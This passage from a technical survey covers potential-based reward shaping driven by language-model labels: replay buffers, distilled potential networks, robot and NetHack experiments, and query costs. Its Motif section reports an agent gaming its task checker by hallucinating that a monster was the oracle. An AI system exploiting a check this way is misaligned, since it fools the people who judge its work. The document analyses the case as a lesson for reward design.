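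A designer might also ask the model how good an action is, which makes the potential depend on the action. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains that the agent must then add the potential back before comparing actions. Suppose the model scores picking up the key at 0.4 and waiting at 0.1, and their optimal values without shaping are 0.81 and 0.729. Shaping subtracts the scores, which leaves 0.41 and 0.629 and makes waiting look better. Adding the scores back restores the right order.

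Even this correction isn't safe for every method. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed converting any reward into a potential that depends on the action and changes over time. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that later work showed this conversion can change the best policy. That later work instead reduces the influence of the advice to zero by the end of training, which is a sensible safeguard whenever a designer isn't sure that the potentials cancel.

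### When the potential changes during training

A potential can change because the designer retrains the network that supplies it, because the code keeps updating the limits it uses to normalize scores, or because a provider replaces the model. If a change happens while the agent is in state sₖ, the code adds the old potential on arrival and subtracts the new one on departure. This leaves

γᵏ[Φ_old(sₖ) − Φ_new(sₖ)]

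in the return.

Retraining once leaves one such term in each episode running at the time, so it does little lasting damage, but constant updates leave one at every step. Suppose normalization lowers every potential by 0.1% per step, perhaps because the highest score so far keeps rising. With γ = 0.99, these terms offset about a tenth of the penalty that exact shaping gives for waiting. At 1% per step, they offset nearly all of it.

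Devlin and Kudenko show how to avoid the leftovers. If t is the time when the agent entered s and t′ is the time when it enters s′, the shaping term should be

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t).

The code has to store the potential it uses when the agent enters a state and subtract that same value when the agent leaves, even if the state's potential has changed since. Every potential it adds then cancels as before, and shaping changes the return by −Φ(s₀, t₀). The potential never has to converge, as the maze experiment with random potentials showed, but it must stay within fixed limits if the task never ends. An even simpler method is to change the potential only between episodes.

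The guarantee is weaker when several agents learn at once. Shaping preserves the Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies where no agent can gain by changing only its own policy, but it can affect which equilibrium the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a game where two agents have to coordinate. Without shaping, the agents learned the best combination less than 10% of the time. Random potentials raised this rate by changing how the agents explored.

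If a provider replaces the model, the designer can keep the old scores and use the new model only for new states. Each state still has one potential, but the two models may use different scales. The designer can measure the difference by having the new model score some of the old states too. If the difference is large, the designer should score every state again and treat this as a retraining.

### Rewards the learner has stored

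Many learners keep a replay buffer, a store of past steps that they reuse. When the potential is retrained, the shaping rewards in the buffer become out of date. Suppose the potential of "door open" rises from 0.7 to 0.9, with γ = 0.9. The table shows what a learner would conclude from old steps in which the agent waited by the door or entered the goal.

| Potentials the code updates | Reward for one wait | Value of waiting forever | Value of entering |
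|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −0.07 | −0.7 | 0.3 |
| Both | −0.09 | −0.9 | 0.1 |
| Only the one on arrival | 0.11 | 1.1 | 0.3 |

If the code updates only the arrival potential, the learner concludes that waiting is better. Updating both gives exact shaping with the new potential.

Updating neither is safe in this example because both steps come from before the retraining, but a buffer usually contains steps from before and after it. Suppose the agent in "no key" tried the route with the key when the potential of "no key" was 0.1, and tried the side door after that potential had risen to 0.4, while the other potentials stayed the same. The route with the key then looks worth 0.81 − 0.1 = 0.71 and the side door 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, although the side door is better.

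Müller and Kudenko cite Devlin and Kudenko's 2012 result as a guarantee for their robot system, which recalculates the stored shaping rewards every time it retrains the potential. Bahrpeyma (2026) disputes this in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. It is unclear from the description whether the system updates both potentials. If it does, the learner is solving a series of problems that each have a fixed potential, so the 2012 result isn't the relevant one.

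Müller and Kudenko's algorithm recomputes the shaping rewards with the updated network. The most natural reading is that it recomputes both potentials in each reward. If so, the learning problem has the same optimal policies after every retraining, so retraining doesn't direct the learner towards a worse policy. But Bahrpeyma is right that this doesn't guarantee stable learning, since the values the learner has to estimate change each time.

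### Correcting the value estimates

The size of that change is known exactly. With shaping, the optimal value of an action is Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s). When the potential changes, the correct value of every action in s therefore changes by

Φ_old(s) − Φ_new(s).

For example, if the potential of "door open" falls from 0.7 to 0.5, the value of entering the goal rises from 0.3 to 0.5. Without a correction, the learner underestimates the value of the open door by 0.2 until it relearns it.

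In a table, the designer can add the difference to every entry. A neural network has no separate entries, but the code can add the difference to its output. After several retrainings, the differences add up to the first potential minus the current one, so the code needs to keep only those two potentials.

Correcting every state has a drawback, which follows from Wiewiora's result that a shaped learner behaves like an unshaped one whose estimates are higher by Φ(s). Before the retraining, the estimates of this unshaped learner are Q + Φ_old. After the correction, they are

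(Q + Φ_old − Φ_new) + Φ_new = Q + Φ_old.

Nothing has changed, so the agent behaves as if the retraining had never happened and gets no benefit from the better potential.

The designer should therefore correct the estimates only for states the agent knows well. In states the agent has hardly visited, the old estimates should stay, so that the new potential can act as a first guess. The two groups are harder to separate with a neural network. One option is to update the rewards stored in the buffer and train the network on them for a while before the agent collects new experience. Because the buffer holds states the agent has visited, this mainly adjusts the estimates for those states.

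## When should the answers be distilled into a learned network?

Distillation is worth the effort when the agent rarely revisits a state the model has already judged, as when states are camera images or a robot's joint positions. The trained network's errors don't change which policies are best, but they can keep the agent from finding one of them.

### Where a lookup table stops working

A table of stored answers works as long as states repeat. In the dungeon game NetHack, messages such as "You find a hidden passage" recur throughout the early levels. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) introduces ONI, a system that labels these messages while the agent plays. A table of labels did almost as well as a network. But when the researchers threw away 99% of the labels, agents using the table did far worse,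 while agents using a network did about as well as before. A network can treat "You kill the jackal!" like "You kill the newt!", even if only one of them has a label.

Robot tasks hardly ever repeat a state. In Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, 18 numbers describe the positions of the arm and the objects. These numbers almost never take the same values twice, so a table would lack an entry at nearly every step.

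Missing entries also do more harm in a table of potentials than in a table of raw bonuses. ONI's table gives an unlabelled message a bonus of 0, so the agent only misses a reward. Suppose a table of potentials also gave unlabelled states a value of 0. With γ = 0.99, moving from a state with potential 0.4 to an unlabelled one would earn 0.99 × 0 − 0.4 = −0.4, which penalises the agent for going somewhere new. A network usually avoids this by giving the new state a potential close to that of similar states.

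The designer can also do without both and ask the model about every state the agent visits. Zhao and colleagues did this in household and science simulations with short episodes, so they didn't have to train an evaluator for each task. Asking about every state is too slow for a robot that trains for a million steps or a NetHack agent that trains for two billion.

### From answers to a network

The designer first collects states, either from recordings or from an agent that explores at random. The collection should include failures, because a network trained only on successful attempts has no examples from which to learn that a dropped object should score low. States that occur often should also remain common in the collection. When Zheng and colleagues removed duplicate messages before drawing pairs for comparison, their agent failed to learn. They suspect that the blank message, which the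 agent sees very often, then appeared in too few pairs for the network to score it reliably.

The model then labels the states, and the kind of label determines how the network learns. With progress scores, training adjusts the network's output f(s) to reduce the average of (f(s) − y)², where y is the model's score. If three similar states have scores of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the single output that gives the smallest error across them is 0.4. The network therefore averages scores across similar states, much as we can average scores from repeated calls on one state. With preference labels, training fits the Bradley–Terry formula from the section on combining answers.

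Next, the designer bounds the output, for example with a sigmoid multiplied by 0.9, and has the code return 0 for terminal states without running the network. Before the agent starts learning, the designer should test the network on labels held out from training. This test shows only whether the network reproduces the language model's answers, which may be wrong.

### What the network's errors can do

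A trained network returns the same number for the same input, so even an inaccurate one is a fixed function of state, and the shaping terms cancel as they would with a table. The code has to switch the network out of training mode first, because in that mode some networks leave out random parts of the calculation (dropout) or adjust each output to the other images in the batch (batch normalization), so the same state could get two potentials.

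Errors can still mislead exploration. A network may give a high score to a kind of state missing from its training data, such as an image in which the arm hides the object from the camera. Suppose such a state gets 0.8 and its neighbours get 0.3. By Wiewiora's result, the agent behaves as if it had started with these numbers as value estimates. With γ = 0.99 and a learning rate of 1, each unrewarded wait lowers the estimate for waiting by at most 1%. The agent must wait at least 98 times before waiting looks worse than moving to a neighbouring state, and it must also lower its estimates for every other action that keeps it there.

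*Beyond Pixels* (2026), a paper on learning robot rewards from a few demonstrations, describes how plateaus and small local peaks in a learned potential can trap exploration, especially in long tasks. It also points out that near misses, such as dropping an object at the last moment, are close to successful states. A network whose output changes smoothly between similar states may score both almost equally, so the agent gets little warning before the drop. As a remedy, the paper adds a second potential that rises with each milestone the robot reaches.

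### A potential learned from image comparisons

Müller and Kudenko's robot experiments with their system, VLM-PBRS, are a full test of a distilled potential. The arm first explores without guidance for 10,000 steps while the program stores camera images. Then, every 4,000 steps, the program draws 20 random pairs from the stored images and asks the vision-language model about each pair once. A single prompt has the model describe what the images have in common, explain how they differ with respect to the goal, and choose the better one or neither. The program adds the new labels to the old ones, trains the network further, and recalculates the stored rewards.

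The system adapts *RL-VLM-F* (2024), the raw-score method mentioned earlier, which makes a second call to extract each label from the first answer. *RL-VLM-F* was designed for large models such as GPT-4 Vision, but Müller and Kudenko used two much smaller models that each run on a single graphics processor. They used Ovis2, with 16 billion parameters, for four Meta-World tasks and Qwen3-VL, with 8 billion, for three tasks in Franka Kitchen, a cluttered simulated kitchen.

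They compared four rewards:

- **Sparse:** 1 for every step in which the object is in its goal position, and 0 otherwise.
- **Dense:** a hand-written reward that uses exact positions, such as the distance from the gripper to the handle.
- **RL-VLM-F:** the sparse reward plus the network's raw score.
- **VLM-PBRS:** the sparse reward plus exact shaping with the network's potential.

The researchers trained the arm with the same learning algorithm, SAC, in every case, with five runs per reward and task. They measured label accuracy in the separate 100-image test that revealed Ovis2's order bias. The table's accuracy figures exclude "no preference" answers.

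| Task | Model | Answers favouring the second image | Correct labels | Exact shaping compared with sparse reward | Raw scores compared with exact shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button | Ovis2 | 81% | 59.4% | Better | Worse |
| Open a window | Ovis2 | 94% | 54.7% | Better | Similar |
| Open a drawer | Ovis2 | 93% | 47.7% | Slightly better | Worse |
| Open a door | Ovis2 | 89% | 48.5% | Slightly better | Worse |
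| Open a microwave | Qwen3-VL | 40% | 75.3% | Better | Similar |
| Turn a burner knob | Qwen3-VL | 41% | 70.2% | Better | Worse |
| Flip a light switch | Qwen3-VL | 56% | 60.4% | Better | Worse |

With the sparse reward alone, many runs never reached the goal and so learned nothing. Exact shaping helped most in the button and window tasks, where every run came close to the best policy within 200,000 steps. In the button task, exact shaping beat the dense reward, which isn't potential-based and may have favoured a slightly wrong policy. In the kitchen, learning was slower and less reliable.

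The average accuracy of the labels doesn't predict when raw scores fail. Raw scores worked with 54.7% correct labels in the window task but failed with 70.2% in the burner task. Where the errors occur probably matters more, because a raw score that is too high in one state can mislead the arm if the arm can stay there.

Ovis2's labels help despite their 54.7% accuracy because most of its errors came from a bias toward the second image, and these errors mostly cancel out when similar pairs appear in both orders. The guidance comes from pairs for which Ovis2 picks the same image in both orders. The published counts imply that it was right about at least 90% of these pairs in the window task and three quarters in the button task, but only about a third in the drawer task. During training, the program queries each pair only once, but randomizing the order has a similar effect.

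The accuracy figures probably overstate how accurate the training labels are. The 100 test images came from expert runs that covered the whole task. An untrained arm mostly produces images in which nothing has happened to the object yet, and those are harder to rank.

The comparison with the sparse and dense rewards has another weakness. Runs with those rewards could keep a million past steps for reuse, while the two methods with a learned network kept only 200,000, which may explain some of the difference. The comparison between raw scores and exact shaping doesn't have this problem.

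### How accurate do the labels have to be?

Müller and Kudenko ran each setting 20 times in their test with artificial labels, described in the first section. Labels that were at least 60% accurate clearly helped. With fewer than half the labels correct, the arm tended to do worse than with the sparse reward early in training but overtook it later, even when every label was wrong.

Müller and Kudenko tentatively attribute the gain to better exploration. Another possible cause is that the potential is positive everywhere, so a step that changes nothing earns a small penalty regardless of the labels. This makes untried actions look better, as the constants in the section on scale do. A run with the same potential in every state would show how much of the gain comes from this penalty.

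The reward in these tasks also limits the harm from wrong labels. Once the object is in place, the arm receives a reward of 1 per step for the rest of the 500-step episode, which can give a discounted return of almost 100 with γ = 0.99. A potential of at most 0.9 is too small to mask that return. In a task that gives a single reward of 1 at the end, wrong labels could slow learning much more. Müller and Kudenko warn that incorrect labels could make learning slower than with the sparse reward.

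They also tried 5, 10, 20 and 40 labels per batch in the four Meta-World tasks. They chose 20, half the number in RL-VLM-F, though 10 and 40 did about equally well. Five gave the worst results in every task, even the drawer and door tasks, where the labels were no better than chance. More labels could hardly have helped the network learn much about those tasks, so a network trained on very few may simply produce a more erratic potential.

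A third test compared two losses for training the network. If the network gives probability p to the label it is learning from, the usual cross-entropy loss is −log p, and the mean absolute error, which researchers have proposed for noisy labels, is 1 − p. When a label contradicts a confident prediction, for example at p = 0.05, the gradient on each of the two scores has size 1 − p = 0.95 with cross-entropy but p(1 − p), or about 0.05, with absolute error, so such labels have little effect on training with absolute error.

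The choice of loss made little difference in the four Meta-World tasks. Müller and Kudenko think this is because the order bias produces wrong labels in both directions, which cross-entropy handles well by pulling the two scores together. The absolute error would follow the majority. If 60% of the labels for a pair favour one image, cross-entropy settles at a score difference of 0.41, while the absolute error keeps widening the gap. For a potential, the smaller gap is usually safer because it limits the effect of a narrow majority that is wrong.

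### Motif and ONI

Earlier systems distilled language-model answers into raw bonuses. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) has three separate stages: a language model labels recorded states, a network learns from the labels, and the agent trains with the frozen network. The recorded states came from NetHack games played by agents at different points in training. Llama 2 70B compared 500,000 pairs of on-screen messages, and a small network learned from these preferences to score single messages.

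The agent's bonus was the message's score divided by a power of the number of times the message had appeared in that episode. Messages that scored below a threshold gave no bonus. An agent trained on this bonus alone reached a higher game score than one trained on the game score itself. Agents trained on both the bonus and the task reward also learned to reach deeper levels, which agents trained on the task reward alone had not learned to do at all.

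Dividing by the count keeps the agent from collecting the same bonus forever, but the bonus can still change the best policy. This seems to have happened in a task that requires finding a character called the oracle deep in the dungeon. The agent almost never left the first level. Instead, it killed a particular monster, ate it to bring on hallucinations, and waited until another monster looked like the oracle, which the program that checks the task counted as success.

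Exact shaping wouldn't have ruled out the trick, because the trick earned the real task reward. Shaping of this kind preserves the policies that are optimal under the task reward, including any that exploit its loopholes. When Klissarov and colleagues reworded the language model's prompt, the agent did learn to go down and find the oracle, so the labels can affect which solution an agent finds first.

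Zheng and colleagues removed the separate stages. In ONI, a language model labels new messages while the agent plays, and the bonus changes as labels arrive. They tested three ways of turning the labels into a bonus, and each could be adapted to supply a potential.

| Variant | Label | How ONI uses it | Changes for a potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashing | Message is helpful (1) or not (0) | Looks it up in a table, with 0 for unlabelled messages | Use a better default and keep it until the agent leaves the state |
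| Classification | The same | A network predicts the label, and the bonus is 1 if "helpful" has a probability above 50% | Use the probability itself |
| Ranking | The better of two messages | A network scores each message, and only scores above a running average earn a bonus | Keep all the scores and fix their scale |

Without a cutoff, the classifier could in principle produce potentials between 0 and 1, but Zheng and colleagues found that its probabilities moved close to 0 or 1 anyway, because each message had only one label. Asking the language model about each message several times would give the network several labels to average.

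In the experiments, classification did slightly but consistently better than hashing, and ranking did no better than classification. These results may not carry over to potentials, because a bonus of 1 for every helpful message can guide an agent through many small steps, while a potential with two levels rewards only the move from the lower to the higher level.

A more basic obstacle is that NetHack's messages describe events. Suppose the network scores "The door opens" at 0.7 and a blank message at 0.1. With γ = 0.99, the agent receives 0.99 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.593 for opening the door. When the message disappears on the next step, it receives 0.99 × 0.1 − 0.7 = −0.601, which cancels the whole reward although the door is still open. A raw bonus doesn't have this problem. For a potential, the caption has to describe what remains true, such as "The door is open", or include a record of past events.

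Motif's approach also depends on telling the language model what to look for. *What Is Worth Representing?* (2026) used Motif as a baseline, but the language model had to judge behaviour without knowing the specific task. The trained network correctly predicted 50.2% of the preferences in a held-out set, no better than guessing, so the agent learned nothing from its bonus.

### Learning from stalls and failures

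More recent robot systems, including *Robo-Dopamine* and *Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026), use learned progress as a potential with exact shaping. *Event2Reward* focuses on how to label attempts that go wrong. If a robot drops a cup on the way to a shelf, nobody can say exactly how much of the task is still complete, but the state is clearly worse than the one just before the drop.

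They therefore combine two kinds of label. For successful recordings without setbacks, the label is the share of the time that has passed. For other recordings, GPT-5.6 Sol marks where progress stalls, falls or recovers. People annotate the same recordings without seeing the model's labels, and a third party reviews the disagreements. On one set of 8,146 recordings, the model and the human annotators agreed about the main type of event in 87.56% of cases.

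The marked events indicate which states the network should score lower than others. Suppose it scores the cup at 0.6 before the drop, 0.55 on the table and 0.5 once the robot has picked it up again. The loss requires the dropped cup's score to be below the lower of the other two by a margin, here 0.1. The penalty is (0.55 − 0.5 + 0.1)² = 0.0225, and training pushes the dropped cup's score down towards 0.4, where the penalty disappears. The time labels set the overall scale, so no one has to choose a score for the dropped cup.

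Nie and colleagues then adapt the network, which has about 4 billion parameters, to the target task and freeze it. Across 40 simulated tasks, adding its potential to the task reward raised the success rate by 18.16 percentage points. The next table shows average success on real robots after 30 minutes of training. Robometer, the best of the other learned rewards, learns partly from comparisons between whole attempts.

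| Tasks | Task reward only | Robometer | Event2Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three precise insertion tasks | 23.3% | 37.8% | 60.0% |
| Three object manipulation tasks | 66.7% | 81.7% | 90.0% |

In a separate test on four simulated tasks, where all the networks started from the same checkpoint, labels for events within an attempt helped more than preferences between whole attempts. This makes sense because shaping depends on changes from one moment to the next, and a preference between two attempts doesn't show when the worse one went wrong.

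These results come from a much larger effort than Müller and Kudenko's. The network first trained on about 20,000 hours of robot and human video, and people checked the event labels. The results show that a good distilled potential can help real robots, but they are weaker evidence of what a language model's labels could achieve without the video training and human checks.

### Freezing or retraining

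A frozen network keeps the agent's learning problem fixed, but the network must score every state the agent reaches later well. Klissarov and colleagues prepared for this by recording agents of different skill levels. Nie and colleagues used demonstrations and flawed attempts from the target task. The problem largely disappears in *Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback* (2024), where the agent learns only from a fixed set of recordings. The network trains on labels for images from those recordings, then scores all the recorded steps before the agent starts learning.

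An agent that learns from scratch has no such recordings. Its early images may show only an arm moving around a closed drawer, so comparing them cannot teach the network that an open drawer is better. Retraining lets the network learn about new states as the agent reaches them.

The drawback is that each retraining shifts the correct values, as the previous section showed, so the critic, the part of the learner that estimates values, has to keep adjusting. With γ = 0.99 and a goal reward of 1, a wasted step lowers the return by at most about 0.01. A critic that has only partly adjusted to a shift of 0.05 can easily make errors larger than that. Müller and Kudenko mention these frequent changes as a possible obstacle to convergence.

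None of these studies compares a frozen potential with a retrained one on the same task. The closest evidence is that ONI's classifier, which kept changing during training, matched Motif's frozen network on three of four NetHack tasks. Motif also needed a billion extra steps of play, guided by the game score, to collect its recordings. But both systems used raw bonuses, so the result doesn't show how well a critic adapts to a changing potential.

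A reasonable compromise is to retrain often at first and freeze the network once new labels no longer change its ranking of a fixed set of test states. In Müller and Kudenko's button and window tasks, the arm's policy was close to the best one after 200,000 of the million training steps. With one retraining every 4,000 steps, about 200 of the 250 retrainings came after that point, when a better potential could do little to improve the policy. If the agent later reaches unfamiliar states, the designer can collect labels for them and retrain once more.

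## What does each choice cost in model queries?

A training run of a million steps can use anywhere from one model call to two million, depending mainly on whether the designer asks about every step, every abstract state or only the task as a whole. Asking a more accurate model often helps more than repeating a question, but the published experiments don't compare the two at equal cost.

### Counting the calls

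Let N be the number of abstract states and T the number of training steps. The table uses N = 200 and T = 1,000,000. The last column gives the number of calls when every question is asked five times and each comparison is asked five times in each order, which makes ten calls per pair.

| Design | Formula, one answer per question | Calls | Calls with repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| One program that computes the potential | 1 | 1 | not needed |
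| Shuffled sets of 30 states, 3 of them in every set | (N − 3)/27, rounded up | 8 | 40 |
| A score for each state | N | 200 | 1,000 |
| A milestone for each state | N + 1 | 201 | 1,001 |
| Sorting by comparison | N log₂ N | about 1,500 | about 15,000 |
| All pairs | N(N − 1)/2 | 19,900 | 199,000 |
| Distillation, 20 comparisons every 4,000 steps | 20T/4,000 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Live scoring, keeping each value until the agent leaves | T | 1 million | 5 million |
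| Live scoring, with a new answer on arrival and departure | 2T | 2 million | 10 million |

(Live scoring that keeps its values also needs one call per episode for the starting state.)

Sorting takes far fewer calls than comparing all pairs because the program infers most of the order. If the model prefers A to B and B to C, the program never asks about A and C. Relying on inference makes the result sensitive to single mistakes. Placing one state among 200 takes about eight comparisons. Zhao and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 92.5% for pairs, and at that rate all eight comparisons are right only 54% of the time. A mistake in the first comparison can put the state in the wrong half of the list.

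A compromise is to compare each state with ten others and fit a Bradley–Terry model to the answers. For 200 states, this takes 200 × 10/2 = 1,000 calls, and a wrong answer is only one of ten about the same state. The comparisons still have to link all the states, directly or through other states, so the designer should choose some pairs at random.

### What published systems spent

When Lin and colleagues asked the model once per pair, they used 2,500 to 6,000 comparisons for each grid task and 1,000 for each physics task. When they collected five answers per pair, they used 5,000 to 11,000 calls per task. The number of queries doesn't grow with the length of training, and they used one trained scoring network for all five training runs.

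Müller and Kudenko collect labels during training, so each run needs new labels. They collect 20 labels every 4,000 steps, or about 5,000 over a million steps, well below their cap of 20,000. Five runs of one task therefore take about 25,000 calls. This is already fewer than the older RL-VLM-F would need, since it collects 40 labels per round with two calls per label and would take 20,000 calls for a single run at the same interval.

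The slowest case is the key-and-door pilot by Hounwanou and colleagues, who turned shaping off because it needed about two model calls per step. Without shaping, the three runs made 92 calls in total, mostly to write plans. The calls took 1.32 hours on an ordinary processor, or about 52 seconds each. A run of 30,000 steps with shaping would need about 60,000 calls, which would take 36 days at that speed. Scores are shorter than plans, so the run would probably take less time, but it would still be far too long for a small test.

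### How to spend 5,000 calls

A designer with 5,000 model calls can ask about more states, repeat each question or use a larger model. The best choice depends on how much of the model's error is random, how much is constant, and how many of the states the labels cover.

Suppose the designer compares neighbouring states using a small model that is right 65% of the time, as Mixtral was in one of Lin and colleagues' grids. Assume it gets 20% of the pairs wrong every time, and each answer about the other pairs has an independent 81% chance of being right. Its overall accuracy is then 0.8 × 0.81, or about 65%. A larger model is right 89% of the time, as Llama-3 70B was in the same grid. Assume each call to it costs as much as five calls to the small model.

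If the labels cover a share c of the pairs and are right for a share q of those, and the order of the remaining pairs is a guess, the share of all pairs in the right order is

cq + (1 − c)/2.

The next table treats each pair separately and compares a task with 1,000 neighbouring pairs to one with 5,000.

| How the designer spends the budget | 1,000 pairs | 5,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| One answer per pair from the small model | 65%, with 4,000 calls left over | 65% |
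| Five answers per pair from the small model | 76% | 55% |
| One answer per pair from the larger model | 89% | 58% |

In the smaller task, every option covers all the pairs, so the larger model is best. Even with unlimited repeats, the small model could not exceed 80%, because repeating a query does not correct the errors it makes every time.

In the larger task, the second and third options cover only a fifth of the pairs, and getting one answer for every pair works best. The larger model would be the better choice here only if its calls cost less than 2.6 times as much as the small model's, because it gains 39 percentage points over guessing on each pair it covers, compared with 15 for the small model (39/15 = 2.6).

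These figures assume that a label gives no information about other pairs. With a trained network, coverage is less of a problem, and 5,000 different pairs can reduce random error about as much as 1,000 pairs with five answers each. Querying new pairs is then usually better than repeating old ones, and the larger model may be the best choice even in the larger task.

The experiments most strongly support using a more accurate model. In Lin and colleagues' harder grids, only the two more accurate models produced useful rewards from the same number of comparisons. But accuracy doesn't always rise with size. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, MiMo-VL-7B averaged 95% on pairs and the ten times larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B averaged 94%. On milestones, the larger model scored 82% and the smaller one 61%. The larger model would therefore have helped a designer who uses milestones but not one who uses comparisons.

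The evidence for repeats is weaker. In Lin and colleagues' study, rewards based on five answers per pair did better than those based on one, but took at least three times as many calls to produce. The closest evidence on querying more states comes from Müller and Kudenko, who found little difference between 10 and 40 comparisons per round, or 2,500 and 10,000 calls over a full run. Extra pairs therefore seem to have added little beyond the first few thousand. Neither study compared all three options using the same number of calls, so the ranking between repeats and new pairs rests mainly on the argument about averaging.

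A designer can use 200 calls to test which kind of error a model makes, by asking twice about each of 100 pairs whose correct ranking is known. If a model with 65% accuracy makes only random errors, its two answers agree about 55% of the time (0.65² + 0.35²). With the mixture of errors assumed above, they agree about 75% of the time. High agreement with low accuracy means that repeats won't help much, and the designer should change the prompt or the model. For half of the pairs, the second call should present the two states in the opposite order, because a bias towards one position otherwise looks like a constant error about the task.

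### Ways to ask less

With a cache, the number of model queries needed for live scoring depends on how many different descriptions the agent meets, not on how many steps it takes. In the DoorKey pilot, a caption with two yes-or-no facts would have had at most four versions, and the model wrote about 30 plans per run. If every plan had eight new subgoals, the model would need to produce 4 × 8 × 30 = 960 scores. At 52 seconds each, that would take 14 hours, compared with 36 days without a cache. Keeping one plan for the whole run would reduce this to 32 scores and less than half an hour.

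**Batching** can mean putting many states into one prompt or sending many separate prompts to the server at once. Putting many states into one prompt reduces the number of calls and tokens, because the model processes the instructions only once. If the instructions take 300 tokens, each caption 20 and each score 5, thirty separate calls use 9,750 tokens, while one call with all thirty captions uses 1,050. Sending separate prompts at once saves time but not calls, and it suits training programs that run many copies of the environment. If the server answers 20 calls per second, 5,000 calls take about four minutes and a million take about 14 hours.

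**Labelling in parallel with training** doesn't reduce the number of calls either, but the agent no longer has to wait for the labels. Suppose 4,000 training steps take two minutes and the 20 labels for them take one. Over 250 rounds, alternating between training and labelling takes 12.5 hours, and running them in parallel takes 8.3. Running them in parallel leaves the potential one round out of date, which is harmless as long as the code changes it as described in the section on fixed potentials.

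**Choosing the questions.** Drawing pairs at random, as Müller and Kudenko do, favours the states the agent visits most. This is sensible for a table, because the agent uses the scores of those states more often, but it can waste calls when training a network. Suppose the drawer is still closed in 90% of the images. Then 81% of random pairs show two closed drawers, and only 18%, an average of 3.6 pairs in a round of 20, compare a closed drawer with one that has moved. If the program reserves half of the pairs for this comparison, the average rises to about 12. The other half should stay random so that common states aren't neglected. Müller and Kudenko leave a better selection method to future work.

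**Repeating only uncertain queries.** The designer can ask about each pair twice and add three more calls only if the two answers differ. With the small model from the allocation example, this averages 2.7 calls per pair instead of 5, and accuracy falls from 76% to 75%. The method saves the most calls when the first two answers usually agree.

Another option is to call the model during training only when the agent seems stuck. *MIRA* (Nourzad and Joe-Wong, 2026) asks a language model for subgoals and example routes before training and stores them in a graph, to which the agent adds its own successful routes. The agent earns credit for behaviour that resembles a stored route. The system calls the model again only if this credit stays near zero for several episodes in a row, which suggests that the graph has nothing useful for the agent's current situation. *MIRA* reports final returns comparable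 to those of methods that call the model often, with far fewer calls during training.

MIRA adds the credit to the learner's estimate of how much better an action is than average, rather than using a potential, and reduces the credit's weight to zero over training. But a system with a potential could use a similar trigger, for example by asking for new labels only when the agent has gone several episodes without reaching a higher potential than before. MIRA also checks new advice before using it. If the token probabilities are available, it calculates the model's confidence from them without extra calls. Otherwise it samples several answers and keeps only advice that recurs, which uses up some of the calls it saved.

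### Writing a program once

PRM4RL (Zhang et al.) needs the fewest model queries, because the model writes a program that computes the potential and no further calls are needed.

In *Automated Rewards via LLM-Generated Progress Functions*, Sarukkai, Shacklett and colleagues (2024) use a similar program for a different kind of reward. They give GPT-4 Turbo a one-sentence task description, the code that defines the state variables, and a few helper functions, such as one that measures the distance between two objects. The model writes a function that returns a progress value for each subtask and indicates whether that value should rise or fall. For swinging a cup, the subtasks are gripping the handles and turning the cup.

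The ProgressCounts system divides the progress values into about 1,000 bins and counts how often the agent has visited each. The agent's bonus for reaching a bin is proportional to 1/√c, where c is the number of visits to that bin so far, so the hundredth visit earns a tenth as much as the first. This reward isn't potential-based, because the code subtracts nothing when the agent leaves a bin. The bonus shrinks with repeated visits, which limits the lasting damage, but the best policy isn't guaranteed to stay the same during training.

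ProgressCounts averaged a 59% success rate on Bi-DexHands, a set of 20 simulated tasks for two robot hands. That is slightly higher than the rate for Eureka, an earlier system in which a language model writes and revises whole reward functions. The two systems differed more in how much training they used. For each task, ProgressCounts tried four programs and Eureka tried 80 reward functions. Each trial took a training run of 100 million steps, so ProgressCounts used 400 million steps per task and Eureka used 8 billion.

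Writing a program takes a model call, and testing it can take compute too. If the designer has to train an agent to find out whether a program is any good, three failed programs waste 300 million training steps. The designer can first run each program on a recording of a successful attempt and see whether measured progress rises, which takes no training and no model calls.

Such a check could also catch the mistakes that Sarukkai and colleagues describe. Without the helper functions, the model included the object's speed in its measure of progress for a catching task, and the success rate fell from 76% to zero. When the model chose the bins itself, it set the wrong ranges for several variables, and success at swinging the cup fell from 97% to zero. For a potential, it is likewise safer to take each variable's range from recorded states than to ask the model for it.

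They also used the progress values directly as a reward, which reduced the average success rate to 45%. This version had only one training run per task, compared with five for the full system, but some of the gaps are very large. With a kettle, for example, success fell from 83% to zero. The result adds to the evidence against raw bonuses, but they didn't test exact shaping with the same programs.

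### What a call has to save

If a model query costs p and a training step costs s, each query must save at least p/s training steps to be worth its price.

Providers usually charge by the token, at a higher rate for the answer than for the prompt. Rates differ widely between models and change often, so the figures here are round assumptions. Suppose a million prompt tokens cost $1 and a million answer tokens cost $5. Comparing two images and briefly explaining the choice might use 1,000 prompt tokens and 300 answer tokens, which would cost $0.0025. The table compares a simulator on a computer that costs $2 an hour with a real robot that costs $50 an hour, including supervision.

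| Where the agent trains | Steps per second | Cost per step | Steps one call must save | Steps 5,000 calls must save |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 100 | $0.0000056 | 450 | 2.25 million |
| Real robot | 10 | $0.0014 | 1.8 | 9,000 |

On the robot, 5,000 calls cost $12.50 and pay for themselves if they save 15 minutes of training. In the simulator, an entire run of a million steps costs $5.56, less than half the cost of the same calls. This is a good reason to use a small model on one's own hardware, as Müller and Kudenko did, or to stop querying the model early, which could have saved about 4,000 of their 5,000 calls in the button and window tasks.

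Counting only saved steps can undervalue the queries, because some runs without shaping never reach the goal. If two in five runs succeed without shaping, the designer needs 2.5 runs on average for one success, which costs $13.90 in the simulator. Shaping that made every run succeed would save $8.34, enough to pay for about 3,300 calls, even if no successful run became shorter.

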